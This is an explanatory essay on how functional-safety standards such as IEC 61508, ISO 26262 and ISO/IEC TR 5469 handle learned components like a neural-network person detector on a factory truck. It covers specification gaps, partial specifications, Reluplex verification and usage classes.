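|---|---|---|
| Safety requirements | What the program must do: report any person within ten metres within a fifth of a second | Validation of the finished software |
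| Architecture | The modules and what passes between them: an object finder sends positions to a list, which a reporter reads | Integration tests of the modules together |
| Module design (ISO 26262 says "unit") | What one module must do: the list keeps every object it receives | Tests of that module alone |
| Code | None of its own, but the code must satisfy the module design | |

The developer needs a written specification throughout. The first three steps each produce one, the programmer needs one to do the fourth, and testers can't judge whether the software passes a test unless someone has written down the right answer.

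According to the 61508 Association's *CASS TOEs for Software Assessment in Relation to IEC 61508-3:2010*, a guide for assessors, the safety requirements must cover accuracy, timing, capacity and tolerance of overload where relevant. They would therefore have had to state how many objects the detector must handle and what it should do with one more, so a reviewer could have questioned the number sixteen before anyone wrote the code.

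Traceability links the documents so that an engineer can follow references from the hazard "truck hits a worker" to the requirement to report people, the list module, the lines of code that add an object, and the test that fills an aisle with crates. An engineer who wants to change those lines can also trace them back to the hazard they guard against. Without these links, a requirement may go unimplemented without anyone noticing.

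The V is weakest at the top, where the requirements are set. The architecture, the code and every test can match the requirements perfectly even when those requirements leave out the kneeling worker. The US National Research Council's *Software for Dependable Systems* (2007) reports that, in one study of fatal accidents, only 3% of the failures caused by developers' mistakes came from bugs, meaning code that departs from its specification. The largest class of problems came from eliciting, recording and analysing requirements. Salay and colleagues point out that the left side of the V assumes that somebody can fully specify a component's behaviour and check each refinement against its specification.

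Changes after release go through the same process. The developer must analyse what a proposed change could affect, then return to the relevant step and work forward again. Maintenance can introduce defects. The National Research Council cites a study in which the US regulator attributed 242 medical device recalls between 1992 and 1998 to faulty software, and 192 of those recalls involved defects introduced during maintenance. The new edition of IEC 61508 adds requirements on regression testing, the repeating of old tests after a change to see whether it has broken anything.

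### How to read a technique table

For each step, the standards list techniques and say how strongly they recommend each one at each grade. IEC 61508 uses four marks. HR means "highly recommended", R "recommended", a dash no recommendation either way, and NR "not recommended". The following table, from the 2010 edition, is about writing the safety requirements:

| Technique | SIL 1 | SIL 2 | SIL 3 | SIL 4 |
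|---|---|---|---|---|
| Semi-formal methods, such as diagrams with fixed meanings | R | R | HR | HR |
| Formal methods, which use mathematical notation | – | R | R | HR |
| Traceability in both directions | R | R | HR | HR |
| Computer-aided specification tools | R | R | HR | HR |

At SIL 1, the truck's developer could write the requirements in carefully structured English, which the 61508 Association says may be acceptable at SIL 1 and 2. At SIL 3, the developer would be expected to add diagrams, a specification tool and links in both directions. At SIL 4, the requirements should also be in mathematical notation. None of this is strictly compulsory, but a developer who leaves out a highly recommended technique, or uses one marked NR, has to record the reason, and an assessor has to find the alternative adequate.

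An annex to the standard grades rigour more directly, on an informal scale from R1 to R3. It suggests R1 for SIL 1 and 2, R2 where available for SIL 3, and the highest rigour available for SIL 4. Applied to the object list:

- R1 has few or no objective criteria for passing. A tester tries the situations that seem important and may or may not think of a crowded aisle.
- R2 has objective criteria, such as the share of the code that the tests have run or the completion of a checklist.
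- R3 requires systematic reasoning that the property holds, such as a proof that the list never loses an object. The proof would break down at the seventeenth.

R2 can still miss this fault. If the program finds the next free position by counting from one to sixteen and starting again, a test with three objects may run every line. A checklist that told the tester to overfill every list would be more likely to catch it.

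ISO 26262 has three marks, ++ for "highly recommended", + for "recommended" and o for no recommendation either way. Salay and colleagues count 75 software techniques in the 2011 edition, 34 of them for individual units. They reproduce this table of ways to handle errors:

| Technique | ASIL A | ASIL B | ASIL C | ASIL D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Static recovery mechanism | + | + | + | + |
| Graceful degradation | + | + | ++ | ++ |
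| Independent parallel redundancy | o | o | + | ++ |
| Correcting codes for data | + | + | + | + |

A detector for a car that only moves around a car park at low speed might need ASIL B. At that grade, the table lists nothing as highly recommended (++), but it does list graceful degradation as recommended. This means the car gives up some of its abilities when something goes wrong, for instance by slowing to walking pace. The city car needs ASIL D, where graceful degradation and independent parallel redundancy are both highly recommended. For the redundancy, the developer would have two different programs look for people at the same time, because two copies of one program would share the same faults.

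### Who checks the work

IEC 61508 requires someone other than the developers to assess the software. At SIL 1, the assessor can be one person who took no part in the work. SIL 2 calls for an independent person or department, and SIL 3 for an independent department or organisation. At these two levels, the stricter choice is more appropriate if the design or technology is new, or if the developer has little experience with similar work. At SIL 4, the assessor should be a separate organisation, and the standard marks both a lone colleague and another department of the company as not recommended (NR). The IEC leaves certification to independent bodies.

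Much of what an assessor sees is paperwork. The 61508 Association's guide lists thirteen checks on the planning stage, all about the software development plan, such as whether it exists, has a revision number and names the people responsible. Later checks are more substantive, such as looking for ambiguity in a sample of the requirements. Assessors don't always agree. In a survey about the main aviation software standard, which the National Research Council cites, 76% of respondents acknowledged inconsistency between approving authorities.

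### Tools and software with a history

Correct code can still produce a faulty program because the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the processor, might drop an instruction, such as the one that stores a worker's position. IEC 61508 sorts development tools by the harm they could do. A text editor needs the least attention because its output does not feed directly into the running program. A testing tool cannot put a fault into the program but might fail to reveal one. A compiler needs the most justification because it can introduce a fault. A 2025 IEC draft of the third edition gives tools their own annex.

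Under ISO 26262, the developer assesses whether a malfunction in each tool could introduce or conceal a fault, and how likely somebody is to notice. Thorough tests of the compiled program may also catch the compiler's mistakes, in which case the compiler needs no separate qualification. If nothing would reveal them, the developer has to qualify the compiler, for example by running it on a large set of test programs.

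Old software may have no documents from the V. Both standards can still accept it on the basis of its operating records, a route called proven in use. This is the only place where ISO 26262 attaches a measured rate to software. An ASIL D component must be shown, with 70% confidence, to have fewer than 10⁻⁹ safety-relevant incidents per hour. That takes 1.2 billion hours without an incident, because a component with exactly that rate would have about a 30% chance of running that long without one. A million private cars, each driven 400 hours a year, would need three years. The fleet of 2,000 robotaxis, at 10 million hours a year, would need 120 years. ASIL B and C require a tenth of the hours, and ASIL A a hundredth.

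The records count only if they are about the same component, or if the developer shows that any changes since then don't matter. The new use must also resemble the old one, and the manufacturer must have had a reliable way of hearing about incidents. IEC 61508 sets similar conditions. Its third edition will bring a 2016 specification on reused software into the main text and extend it to SC 3 and SC 4.

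Similarity of use is the hardest condition to judge. The detector might run for a decade in a factory whose aisles never hold more than ten objects, then miss a worker on its first day in a crowded warehouse. A similar failure destroyed an Ariane 5 rocket in 1996. Its designers had reused a component from Ariane 4, and a number for horizontal velocity overflowed on the new rocket. The National Research Council notes that Ariane 5 did not need the function the component was performing.

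### Does following the standards make software fail less often?

Each SIL allows a tenth as many failures as the one below. According to the tables, a developer moves from SIL 2 to SIL 3 by adding measures such as diagrams, traceability and stricter testing, but why should those additions cut failures by a factor of ten? NASA researchers Patrick Graydon and Michael Holloway organised a workshop on such questions in 2014. In *Planning the Unplanned Experiment*, they conclude that there is "little compelling evidence" that software safety standards work overall, and their examples include IEC 61508 and ISO 26262. They regard relying on such standards without collecting data as an unplanned experiment.

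The few comparisons of software certified to different levels are not encouraging. One study looked at aircraft software certified to Levels A and B of DO-178B, the aviation standard of the time. Level A is for software whose failure could be catastrophic, and its main extra requirement is a very thorough kind of test coverage. The National Research Council reports that the study found no discernible difference between the levels in how many anomalies remained, many of which were serious and safety-related. In a survey, 59% of respondents said that this kind of testing rarely revealed errors, and 12% said that it never did. The study compared neighbouring levels that differ mainly in one technique, so it provides little evidence about the gap between the lowest and highest grades. It also covered only aircraft software, but its result should worry the makers of any graded standard.

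Microsoft spent many millions of dollars on a security certification for Windows 2000. Windows Server 2003, which the company developed with extra measures such as automatic code analysis, had about half the rate of critical vulnerabilities even before it was certified. These figures come from a committee member who worked on the comparison at Microsoft, and a security certificate that concentrates on security features is rather different from a SIL. Still, the comparison shows that certified software doesn't always have a lower failure rate than uncertified software.

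Defenders of the standards usually point to aviation, where software has contributed to very few accidents. Graydon and Holloway find this unconvincing because developers' care might explain both the good record and the conformity to the standard, and because nobody has measured the correlation between the two. It is also uncertain how far success with older systems carries over to more complex and autonomous ones. A more modest defence is that the standards require things that safe software plainly needs. If a company loses track of its versions, for example, it may test one program and ship another. This defence seems right, but meeting those requirements may not be enough to make software safe.

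The standards might also help indirectly. The National Research Council thinks much of the benefit of DO-178B may come from the culture of caution its demands encourage. Some participants in the NASA workshop thought a standard keeps incompetent companies out, or gives certifiers the leverage to insist on a safer design. Several added that the best teams would build acceptably safe software without one. Any of these effects would be a good reason to keep the standards, but none is evidence that software built to them achieves a particular failure rate.

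Practitioners seem to see the need for other evidence too. The 61508 Association's guide originally stopped at SIL 2. The association extended it to SIL 3 after gaining experience with it, on the condition that assessors have independent oversight and, wherever possible, also use arguments from the software's operating history. The guide still doesn't fully cover SIL 4. The 2025 draft of IEC 61508 keeps the technique tables.

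John McDermid, a software safety researcher, proposed at the NASA workshop testing directly whether standards work better at higher integrity levels. Researchers could compare how many dangerous faults turn up after release in SIL 1, SIL 2 and SIL 3 software. The companies that hold the records may not want to share them, partly because they fear lawsuits, and they don't all count faults the same way.

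The National Research Council went further and called claims of extraordinary dependability based on following a process "unsubstantiated, and perhaps irresponsible". It wanted each developer to state explicitly what the software will do and in what environment, and then present evidence for those claims that outsiders can examine. Some of that evidence would still be about process, for instance to show that the program on the truck is the one that passed the tests.

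## Can a component fail if nobody can write down what it should do?

Testers of hand-written software compare what the program does with a specification written beforehand. A specification for the person detector would have to define what counts as a person, and nobody can write a complete definition. "Has a head and two legs" leaves out a worker whose legs are behind a crate, and a rule loose enough to include her will probably also include a coat on a hook. A failure is a departure from the intended function, so if nobody can state that function, it may seem that the detector can't fail, or that whether it has failed is a matter of opinion.

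### Examples in place of a rule

Spanfelner, Richter and colleagues at the testing company TÜV SÜD and the car supplier Bosch raised this problem in *Challenges in applying the ISO 26262 for driver assistance systems* (2012), soon after ISO 26262 came out. Their first example is an airbag. It is meant to protect people in an accident, but a computer can't measure "accident", so engineers specify a certain acceleration instead. In one case that reached a court, a pothole produced that acceleration and the airbag went off, leading to an accident, even though the software had done exactly what the specification required. Engineers can still study such a rule in advance and work out which events produce an ambiguous acceleration. There are usually few such events.

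With object recognition, engineers have no such rule to study. They have samples, perhaps thousands of hours of driving with the objects marked, which cover a tiny part of what a car may meet. A training program fills in the rest. Spanfelner and colleagues illustrate the danger with a few points that lie nearly on a straight line. The program finds the best straight line through them, but the points come from a wave, which soon curves away from any such line.

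This leaves a gap in the V. For the truck, the hazard leads to the requirement "report any person within ten metres", and the next document should explain how the program's parts will achieve that. If the program is a neural network, that document describes a general-purpose network and a training procedure, which might be much the same for a network that sorts fruit. Only the training turns it into a person detector, and nobody has specified the result. Testers can confirm that every artificial neuron does its arithmetic correctly, but Spanfelner and colleagues point out that this does little to show that the vehicle meets its safety goals.

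In 2017, Salay and colleagues suggested that perception may be "inherently unspecifiable". A vehicle that moves among people has to recognise human categories such as "pedestrian", and they cite evidence that rules capture these only partly and that examples are needed too. If so, learning may be the only way to build a pedestrian detector. But examples are a poor substitute for a specification, because they are always incomplete, may not be representative, and tend to include few dangerous situations. The trained network's agreement with the examples also proves little, because the training program adjusted the network until it agreed with them.

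Salay and colleagues were right to put "may be" before "inherently", because in one sense a complete rule does exist. A trained network gives an answer for every possible image, and anybody could print out its numbers. But there is no rule that people can read and recognise as correct before they rely on it. Such a rule would also have to refer to what is in the aisle, and the network receives only the image.

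### A missed person is still a failure

For Avižienis and colleagues, a gap in the specification doesn't excuse a failure, so a detector that reports "clear" with a worker in front of it has failed. People can see this without a definition of "person" because they apply the word reliably to individual cases, and that is all the 2004 definition of failure requires. Salay and colleagues note that a general requirement such as "identify pedestrians", though abstract, can be complete and traced to the hazard it guards against.

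Some cases will be disputable, such as whether the truck should stop for a shop-window dummy, a forklift driver inside his cab, or an arm reaching round the end of a rack. The factory can settle these one at a time, and they don't cast doubt on whether the truck should stop for a woman walking across the aisle.

The definition is much less helpful before the truck starts work. With the hand-written detector, engineers could change "standing or walking" to "standing, walking or kneeling", and testers could check the new version. With the learned detector, engineers can add photographs of kneeling workers to the training set, but they still won't know what the network has learned from them or how many other gaps remain. An assessor who has to approve the detector beforehand therefore has only examples to compare it with, even though an accident investigator could later say that it failed.

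### Where is the fault?

A worker crosses the aisle carrying a sheet of cardboard that hides her from her knees to her shoulders. The network computes a score of 0.3 for "person", but the detector reports people only above 0.5. The low score is an error, and the detector fails when it outputs "clear". The truck then hits her. From the error onward, the chain is the same as it was for the sixteen-entry list, but it is unclear what fault started it.

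The obvious candidate for the fault is a gap in the training data. Suppose that only 200 of the million training photographs show people behind large objects. The engineers could add 5,000 more, retrain the network and see whether it now detects the woman it missed. But Salay and colleagues warn that retraining can produce a different network even when the data stay the same, so the retrained network might have detected her even without the new photographs. To find out whether the photographs made the difference, the engineers would have to train several networks with them and several without. Every training set also has gaps, so if each gap counted as a fault, every learned component would be full of faults, most of which never hurt anybody.

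A wrong label looks more like a traditional fault. Perhaps the people who marked the photographs were in a hurry and labelled some half-hidden workers as "package". Somebody can find and correct that mistake, as with the line of code. But one wrong label in a million may make no difference to the network, so finding one doesn't show that it caused the collision.

The fault could lie in the training objective even if the data are perfect. If every mistake counts equally, a network that misses all 200 of the half-hidden people still agrees with 99.98% of the marks, so learning to find them would barely improve its score. A missed worker also counts as no worse than a needless halt. The threshold of 0.5 involves a similar trade-off, because a threshold of 0.25 would have stopped the truck for her but also for many more shadows. Avižienis and colleagues classify decisions like these as deliberate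 faults without malice, which generally result from trade-offs. They add that people often recognise such decisions as faults only after the system has behaved unacceptably.

Or perhaps there was no fault, because the developer had said that the detector would miss one person in 5,000, and she was that person. Spanfelner and colleagues come close to this view when they write that, for the software designer, a program that handles the sample data correctly is basically correct. But they add that, measured against the safety goals, there is a systematic error, because the designers chose an unsuitable model or had insufficient data.

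"No fault" is the least convincing of these answers. The 2004 taxonomy defines a fault as the supposed cause of an error, so an error without a fault would have no cause. An error rate describes how often the detector goes wrong but doesn't explain why it missed this woman. An insurer who expects a hundred house fires a year can still ask what started each one. The miss may well be within the agreed limit, which would make it a service failure but not a dependability failure, and it would still have a cause.

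People should be able to name different causes depending on what they can change. The data engineer can add photographs, and the truck's manufacturer can stop relying on a camera alone. The pixels of the worker in the dark coat match a shadow's, so better data and labels may not help at all. If so, it is more useful to place the fault in the lighting, the camera or the decision to use them in that aisle. The failure is systematic in every case, since the same network will normally give the same answer to the same image. But exactly the same image will hardly ever come back, so testers may struggle to reproduce the collision. Avižienis and colleagues call such faults "elusive", and say that most faults left in large, complex programs are elusive too.

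### Writing down part of the rule

Even if nobody can completely specify what counts as a person, engineers can write down some of what they know. Salay and Czarnecki (2018), in *Using Machine Learning Safely in Automotive Software*, proposed replacing the complete specification that ISO 26262 expects with the strongest partial one available, and adding requirements for the data. By their weighted count, about half of the standard's verification and testing methods can't be used without a specification, so even a partial one is useful.

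Their partial specifications contain several kinds of statement:

- A necessary condition is true of everything in the category. A pedestrian is less than 8 feet tall, so a taller object is very probably something else.
- A sufficient condition is enough to put something in the category. An object with two legs, two arms, a torso and a head, properly connected and in a standing posture, is very probably a pedestrian. Somebody in a wheelchair doesn't meet it and is a pedestrian all the same.
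- An invariant is a change that should make no difference. If the detector finds a pedestrian, it should still find her when she appears one pixel further to the right, or when it is snowing.
- Context can help too. A figure in a shop window is probably a mannequin.

Each statement covers an unlimited number of images, which no training set does. Engineers can use a statement to generate extra training data, guide training, check the finished network and monitor the detector while the truck is running. The data requirements deal with what the statements leave out. The data must cover the range of situations the detector will meet, with more examples where a mistake would be more dangerous. For the truck, that might mean a minimum number of photographs of people who are kneeling, carrying things or half hidden by racks.

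Salay and Czarnecki raise the most serious objection themselves and call it the grounding problem. The sufficient condition defines "pedestrian" in terms of legs, arms and heads, but nobody can completely specify what a leg looks like in an image either. They suggest describing a body as a wire frame of connected parts, which a computer can match against pixels. Engineers have used such models to detect pedestrians, but the models still learn partly from examples.

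The grounding problem affects the statements that matter most for safety. The 8-foot limit is comparatively easy to check, if the truck can measure height, but it can only establish that something is not a person. It can prevent a needless halt for a tall rack, but it cannot reveal that the detector has missed somebody. To catch missed people, a monitor needs a sufficient condition, one that establishes that something is a person regardless of the network's output. The height limit might even do harm, because if the detector mistakes a worker and her stepladder for one object, the rule would discard them both.

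### The data as the specification

A simpler proposal is to treat the marked photographs as the specification, so that the detector is required to agree with the marks on this particular million images. Engineers can give the collection a version number, review it for gaps and trace each group of photographs to a hazard. Spanfelner and colleagues already describe the samples as a "partial specification", and these samples are often the most detailed statement anyone has of what the detector should do.

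Taken literally, however, the requirement is far too easy to meet. A program could store the million photographs, look up the answer for each, and output "clear" for every other image. It would meet the specification perfectly, but a vehicle relying on it would not stop for a worker in its path. A specification is useful for safety because it also covers cases that nobody has tried. The requirement can also be too strict, because a properly trained network will seldom agree with every mark, and some of the marks will be wrong.

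Developers avoid the lookup trick by testing the network on photographs kept out of its training. This is sensible, but it makes those photographs a sample for estimating how often the detector will go wrong, and the estimate is only as good as their resemblance to the aisle. Data requirements are worth having because they can improve that resemblance, but they describe the examples, not the behaviour the truck needs.

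### If a human can see it

People can recognise a person without being able to state the rule they use, so their eyesight might serve as the standard. *If a Human Can See It, So Should Your System* (Hu, Salay and colleagues, 2022) turned this idea into requirements that a computer can check. The network should be unaffected by any change to an image that makes no difference to people.

Hu and colleagues had to find out how much change people tolerate. About 2,000 participants saw each image for a fifth of a second and decided whether it contained a car. Some images were originals, and others had one of eight alterations, such as frost, blur or a change in brightness. The researchers measured each alteration on a scale of visual change, where 0 means that people can't see the change or that it improves the picture. They then found the point at which people did significantly worse than on the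 originals. For frost, that point was 0.84, so the network's accuracy must not drop as long as frost has changed the image by no more than 0.84. A companion requirement is only that the network keep giving the same answers, so testing it doesn't require correct labels.

The experiment is fairly quick to repeat. Each alteration took 5,000 answers, with a fifth of a second of viewing for each, or about 17 minutes in total. A factory would have to repeat it, though, because the limits depend on the images. For a second collection of images, which had a lower resolution, the limit for frost was 0.61.

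None of the 13 image classifiers that Hu and colleagues tested met the requirements with 95% confidence, partly because the test is strict. ResNet50, a widely used network, classified 99.53% of the original images correctly and 99.08% of those with added noise. Given the statistical spread that they report for that comparison, a network would have had to score about one percentage point higher on the noisy images than on the originals to pass. ResNet50 could not have done that even with a perfect score, unless the spread had also shrunk. But some shortfalls were too large to attribute to the test's strictness, particularly on the low-resolution images, where one network's accuracy dropped from 99.4% to 91.3% when the contrast changed.

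The main weakness of these requirements is that they compare the network only with itself. In an example from Hu and colleagues, a network that recognises one of three original images and a third of the altered ones meets the accuracy requirement. A detector that outputs "clear" for every image never changes its answer, so it would fully satisfy the companion requirement. The requirements are therefore useful only alongside other evidence that the detector works on ordinary images. They also cover only alterations to a single picture, such as frost on the lens, so they do not test whether a detector that recognises a standing worker also recognises a kneeling one. Hu and colleagues studied only cars and left other visual tasks to later work.

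Human eyesight may be too low a standard for a factory. It fits the "competent and careful" driver that regulators use as a benchmark for road vehicles, but people also miss workers in dark coats in unlit aisles, and a factory owner with a laser scanner could reasonably expect better detection.

### Not having to recognise people

The factory could also avoid the problem. Salay and Czarnecki propose that engineers ask at the start of development whether a safety requirement can be specified completely. If it can, they should program it instead of using learning. "Detect all pedestrians within 10 metres" can't be specified completely, but "detect obstacles within 10 metres" can, in their view, because radar or laser sensors and ordinary signal processing can do the job. Every pedestrian is an obstacle, so a truck that stops for all obstacles stops for all pedestrians. The network can still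 recognise people for other purposes, such as planning a smoother route.

This seems the best answer for the factory truck. The woman with the cardboard would be safe because her appearance wouldn't matter. The truck would also stop for empty boxes and loose plastic film, and the owner can decide whether that is acceptable. To define "obstacle" precisely, engineers have to choose a minimum size and perhaps a minimum reflection, and a worker's hand or a very dark coat might fall below those limits. But engineers can read the limits, argue about them and test objects on either side of them.

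On the road it is harder to do without recognition. Salay and Czarnecki mention the rare case in which a car must hit one of two obstacles and needs to know which is the pedestrian. A much more common difficulty is that a pedestrian on the pavement isn't yet an obstacle but may step into the road. The car has to slow down for her, but it can't slow down for every lamp post. Salay and Czarnecki also say that an automated car should plan more cautiously around a pedestrian because her next movement is unpredictable. The safety of a city car therefore probably has to depend on some of the function that can't be specified.

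### A learned component that has a specification

Whether a specification exists depends on the task, and some learned software has one. ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft, uses the distance, direction and speed of another aircraft, and a few other measurements, to choose one of five pieces of advice: clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right. Its developers first put the advice in a table, which they calculated from a mathematical model of encounters between aircraft. The table took up more than 2 gigabytes, which was a concern for certified aircraft computers, so they explored neural networks as a replacement and arrived at 45 small ones that together need less than 3 megabytes.

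An engineer who doubts a network's advice can look up the table's answer for the same situation. But the table has a finite number of entries, and the distance between two aircraft can fall between them. Developers had tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but those tests can't rule out a wrong answer at an untested value. *Reluplex* (2017) describes a method of proving statements about the network's answers for all of these values at once.

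To prove that a network never advises a strong turn when there is plenty of time left, the program searches for a counterexample, an input with plenty of time left for which the network does advise one. If the program can show that no such input exists, the statement is true for every value in the range. The search is difficult because the network has 300 ReLUs, simple units that pass on a positive number unchanged and replace a negative one with zero. Each ReLU has two possible states, so a program that tries every combination must check 2³⁰⁰ of them in the worst case.

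Reluplex postpones most of those choices. Suppose a tiny network's output equals its input for inputs between 0 and 1, and the question is whether the output can be at least 0.5. The program starts with every value at 0, then raises the output to 0.5 because 0 is too low. The unit that feeds the output now has an input of 0 and an output of 0.5, which is impossible for a ReLU, so the program raises that unit's input to 0.5 as well. This requires raising the network's input to 0.5, which is within the allowed range. The program has found an answer without trying any ReLU's two states separately. On the ACAS Xu networks, it did have to try the two states separately for some ReLUs, but after it had done so for about a tenth of them, the states of all the others often followed.

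The researchers used *Reluplex* to prove that the networks give no unnecessary advice to turn, that they give no inconsistent alerts in regions which should have the same advice, and that they don't give strong alerts when there is still a long time before the aircraft come too close vertically. For speed, the program used rounded arithmetic. It checked regularly that the rounding errors had not grown too large, but this does not strictly guarantee that its conclusions are correct.

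The statements are partial specifications. They don't establish that the networks match the table everywhere, or that two aircraft will never collide. If the model behind the table left out some way pilots behave, the table would be wrong, and so would a network that matched it. *Reluplex* reports that a network can sometimes do better than the table because the network's advice varies smoothly between entries. Such a network departs from its specification but performs its function better, so it hasn't failed under the 2004 definition.

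The person detector is hard to verify partly because the network is large, but also because nobody can define a person in terms of its inputs. ACAS Xu receives distances, angles and speeds, so an engineer can write "plenty of time left" as a condition on one of the numbers that describe the encounter. The detector receives pixels, and nobody can write "a person within ten metres" as a condition on pixels. *Conv-Reluplex* (2026) presents a verification framework for convolutional networks, a type often used for images, and takes the success with ACAS Xu as a sign that the technique could work on real-world networks. With such a tool, engineers might prove that no slight change in brightness would make the detector lose a worker it has found in a particular photograph. The proof would apply only to images close to that photograph. To cover the woman behind the cardboard, engineers would first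 need a picture of her that somebody had marked as showing a person.

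## What does IEC 61508 demand when the software is learned?

The current edition of IEC 61508, from 2010, mentions artificial intelligence in one row of its table on software architecture. The row, titled "Artificial intelligence – fault correction", has a dash at SIL 1 and NR ("not recommended") at SIL 2, 3 and 4. The truck's person detector has to meet SIL 3. If the row covers the detector, the developer must justify the use of a neural network to an assessor.

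The row probably doesn't cover a person detector, because a person detector doesn't correct faults. Part 7 of the standard, which explains each technique, describes software that predicts faults in a running system and corrects them or limits their effects. The software's rules might come directly from the specification, so that engineers could check them against it. This fits the expert systems of the 1980s, in which programmers typed in rules such as "if the pressure rises while the valve is open, suspect the gauge", but nobody can write down the rules a person detector uses.

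Engineers have nevertheless often read the row as a ban on all AI above SIL 1. That is stricter than the text, since NR ("not recommended") allows justified exceptions. But the narrower reading doesn't help developers much, because the rest of the standard still applies and a trained network leaves a gap in the V-model.

The Institution of Engineering and Technology (IET), a British professional body, calls this a "gap". *The Application of Artificial Intelligence in Functional Safety* (IET, 2024) explains that developers build AI with very different methods from those that safety standards recommend, so they have to justify it with alternative safety arguments. British regulators normally look for conformity with standards or other codes of good practice. Where there are none, a developer can argue from first principles, though the IET recommends caution if the consequences could be severe.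 The IET suggests ten "pillars of assurance", on topics such as data, security and human factors, but warns that following them may not be enough to comply with the law.

### Six ways to use AI around a safety function

The international committees first tried to fill the gap themselves in January 2024, with ISO/IEC's *Artificial intelligence — Functional safety and AI systems* (2024), better known as TR 5469. As a technical report, it gives information but sets no requirements. India has since adopted the same text as a national standard, the Bureau of Indian Standards' *Artificial Intelligence — Functional Safety and AI Systems* (2024).

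TR 5469 covers three uses of AI. The AI may carry out a safety function, as the person detector does. It may control a machine while a conventional safety function protects against its mistakes. Or engineers may use it to develop a safety function. IEC 61508 ranks ways of reducing risk, with inherently safe design first, then guards and protective devices, then information for users. TR 5469 deals only with the second, so it gives no method for using AI to create an inherently safe design, such as a truck too slow to hurt anybody.

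TR 5469 defines tolerable risk by "the current state of the art", whereas IEC 61508 defines it by the current values of society. This may be a slip, but taken literally it would make tolerable risk depend on what engineers can achieve. The risk from the best detector anyone could build might then count as tolerable even if it missed many people.

The report sorts AI first by its role, into six usage levels. The examples here apply them to the truck:

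| Usage level | Role of the AI | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A1 | In the safety system, with automated decisions possible | The person detector makes the truck brake |
| A2 | In the safety system, with no automated decisions | A network checks the camera for signs of wear |
| B1 | Used only in development, for a function that can make automated decisions | A learning program works out braking distances, which a programmer puts into ordinary code |
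| B2 | Used only in development, with no automated decisions by the function | A program helps engineers design a display that shows a supervisor the camera's condition |
| C | Outside the safety function, but able to affect it indirectly | A route planner avoids busy aisles, so fewer people get in the truck's way |
| D | Outside the safety function and separated so that it has no effect on it | A network counts pallets on its own computer |

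The levels can be hard to tell apart. TR 5469 warns that the evaluation of a diagnostic function at level A2 can change with its role. If the wear check is the only way to detect a failing camera, the truck's safety depends heavily on that check, even though it does not control the brakes.

At levels A1 to C, all learning must finish during development. Only a component at level D may keep learning in use. A detector that kept learning from the factory's aisles might improve, but ISO/IEC points out that its behaviour would gradually drift from what testers had examined.

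### Technology classes

The other half of the scheme concerns how much of the existing standards an engineer can apply to the technology:

- Class I means that engineers can develop and review it with existing functional safety standards.
- Class II means that existing standards achieve only part of what safety requires, but engineers can identify further requirements and methods that achieve the rest.
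- Class III means that the existing standards are not enough and no known methods make up the difference.

Usage level and class together determine what to do:

| | Class I | Class II | Class III |
|---|---|---|---|
| Levels A1 to C | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards and a suitable set of further requirements | No suitable set of properties and methods known in 2024 |
| Level D | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards | Apply existing standards |

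This is surprisingly strict at level C. That level includes AI that clearly reduces the risk further and whose failure isn't critical, yet a class III route planner at this level has no recognised path to acceptance, just like a class III person detector. The factory would have to separate the planner completely from the safety function or find methods that move it into class II.

### Classifying the person detector

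The detector decides without human help whether the truck brakes, so its usage level is A1. Its training ends before the factory takes delivery, as that level requires.

Its class is harder to determine because its elements can belong to different classes. The lowest elements are the processor, the machine code and the software libraries that multiply and add numbers. Engineers can specify what a multiplication should produce and check that it does, so TR 5469 treats such libraries as class I. The same goes for the program that translates the network into machine code. Even the network before training, with its millions of numbers still unset, resembles an ordinary software library, because it contains almost no knowledge about people or trucks.

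That leaves the numbers that training produces. They would be class I if an engineer had chosen them by hand using knowledge of the application. Learned numbers can also qualify if engineers can analyse and verify them afterwards. Suppose a program learned a formula for the truck's stopping distance, with one number for speed and another for load. An engineer could check both against the laws of motion and then treat the formula like any other engineering knowledge. The millions of numbers in the person detector are not class I because nobody can verify them this way, as they don't correspond to steps in human reasoning.

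Whether they are class II or III depends partly on the truck. A component belongs in class II only if the additional methods achieve "the necessary risk reduction", and the detector was allowed one miss in 5,000 demands. Suppose the engineers could show convincingly only that it misses fewer than one person in 50. The detector could then be class II on a truck that needs a SIL 1 function that may fail on one demand in 50, but the same network with the same evidence would be class III on a truck that needs SIL 3.

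The classes therefore differ from most categories in a safety standard. An engineer can determine the SIL that a function needs before writing any software, but a developer learns whether a network is class II only by finding methods that are good enough, and by then most of the safety argument is complete. The supplier also has a commercial reason to decide that its methods are good enough. TR 5469 gives little help with borderline cases. It describes deep learning models as more likely to be class II or III, and presents the scheme as only "an example".

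### From properties to acceptance criteria

For technology that existing standards don't fully cover, TR 5469 uses a "three-stage realisation principle". The stages are acquiring data, deriving knowledge from the data and human expertise, and processing new inputs to produce outputs. For the detector, these are collecting photographs, training the network and running it on the truck. At each stage, the developer states the properties the system should have, finds methods that address them and derives acceptance criteria from those methods.

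For example, the truck's developer might proceed as follows:

- *Data.* The photographs should cover the people whom the truck will meet. Engineers survey the aisles and list the postures, clothes and lighting they find. They accept the collection if it has at least 5,000 photographs of each kind.
- *Training.* The result shouldn't depend on luck. Engineers train ten networks on the same photographs and accept the procedure if none of the ten misses noticeably more people than the others.
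- *Operation.* The detector should cope with a dirty lens. Engineers add artificial dirt to test images and accept the detector if it still finds everyone whom a human observer can see.

All three criteria are sensible, but none includes a probability of hitting somebody. The developer has to connect them to the tolerable risk in an overall argument. The report lists the British, French and German rules and positive risk balance as possible benchmarks for this. IEC 61508 stipulates the connection for hand-written software. With learned software, a developer who follows the three stages has to explain why 5,000 photographs of each kind, ten similar networks and a test with artificial dirt are enough to ensure fewer than one miss in 5,000.

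This is harder, but arguably more honest, because an explicit argument at least shows an assessor which step is weak.

### What can go wrong with the properties

The report reviews the properties that matter for AI and what can undermine them, including factors that involve the people around the machine. At higher levels of automation, an operator may know less about what the system is doing and has fewer chances to intervene. A human supervisor doesn't necessarily solve this. In one of the report's examples, a car drives slowly because it has detected black ice. The driver, who hasn't noticed the ice, doesn't understand why the car is going so slowly and takes over.

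Another property is explainability, which means that people can understand the main factors behind a result. TR 5469 separates it from transparency, which means that information about the system's internal processes is available. A printout of the person detector's numbers would make it very transparent, but wouldn't help people understand why it gave a particular result. An explanation can also be clear but wrong. For example, a program might highlight a worker's helmet as the reason for a "person" signal when the network was mostly responding to the yellow line the worker was walking along. An engineer who believed the program might conclude that the network needs to see a helmet to detect a person.

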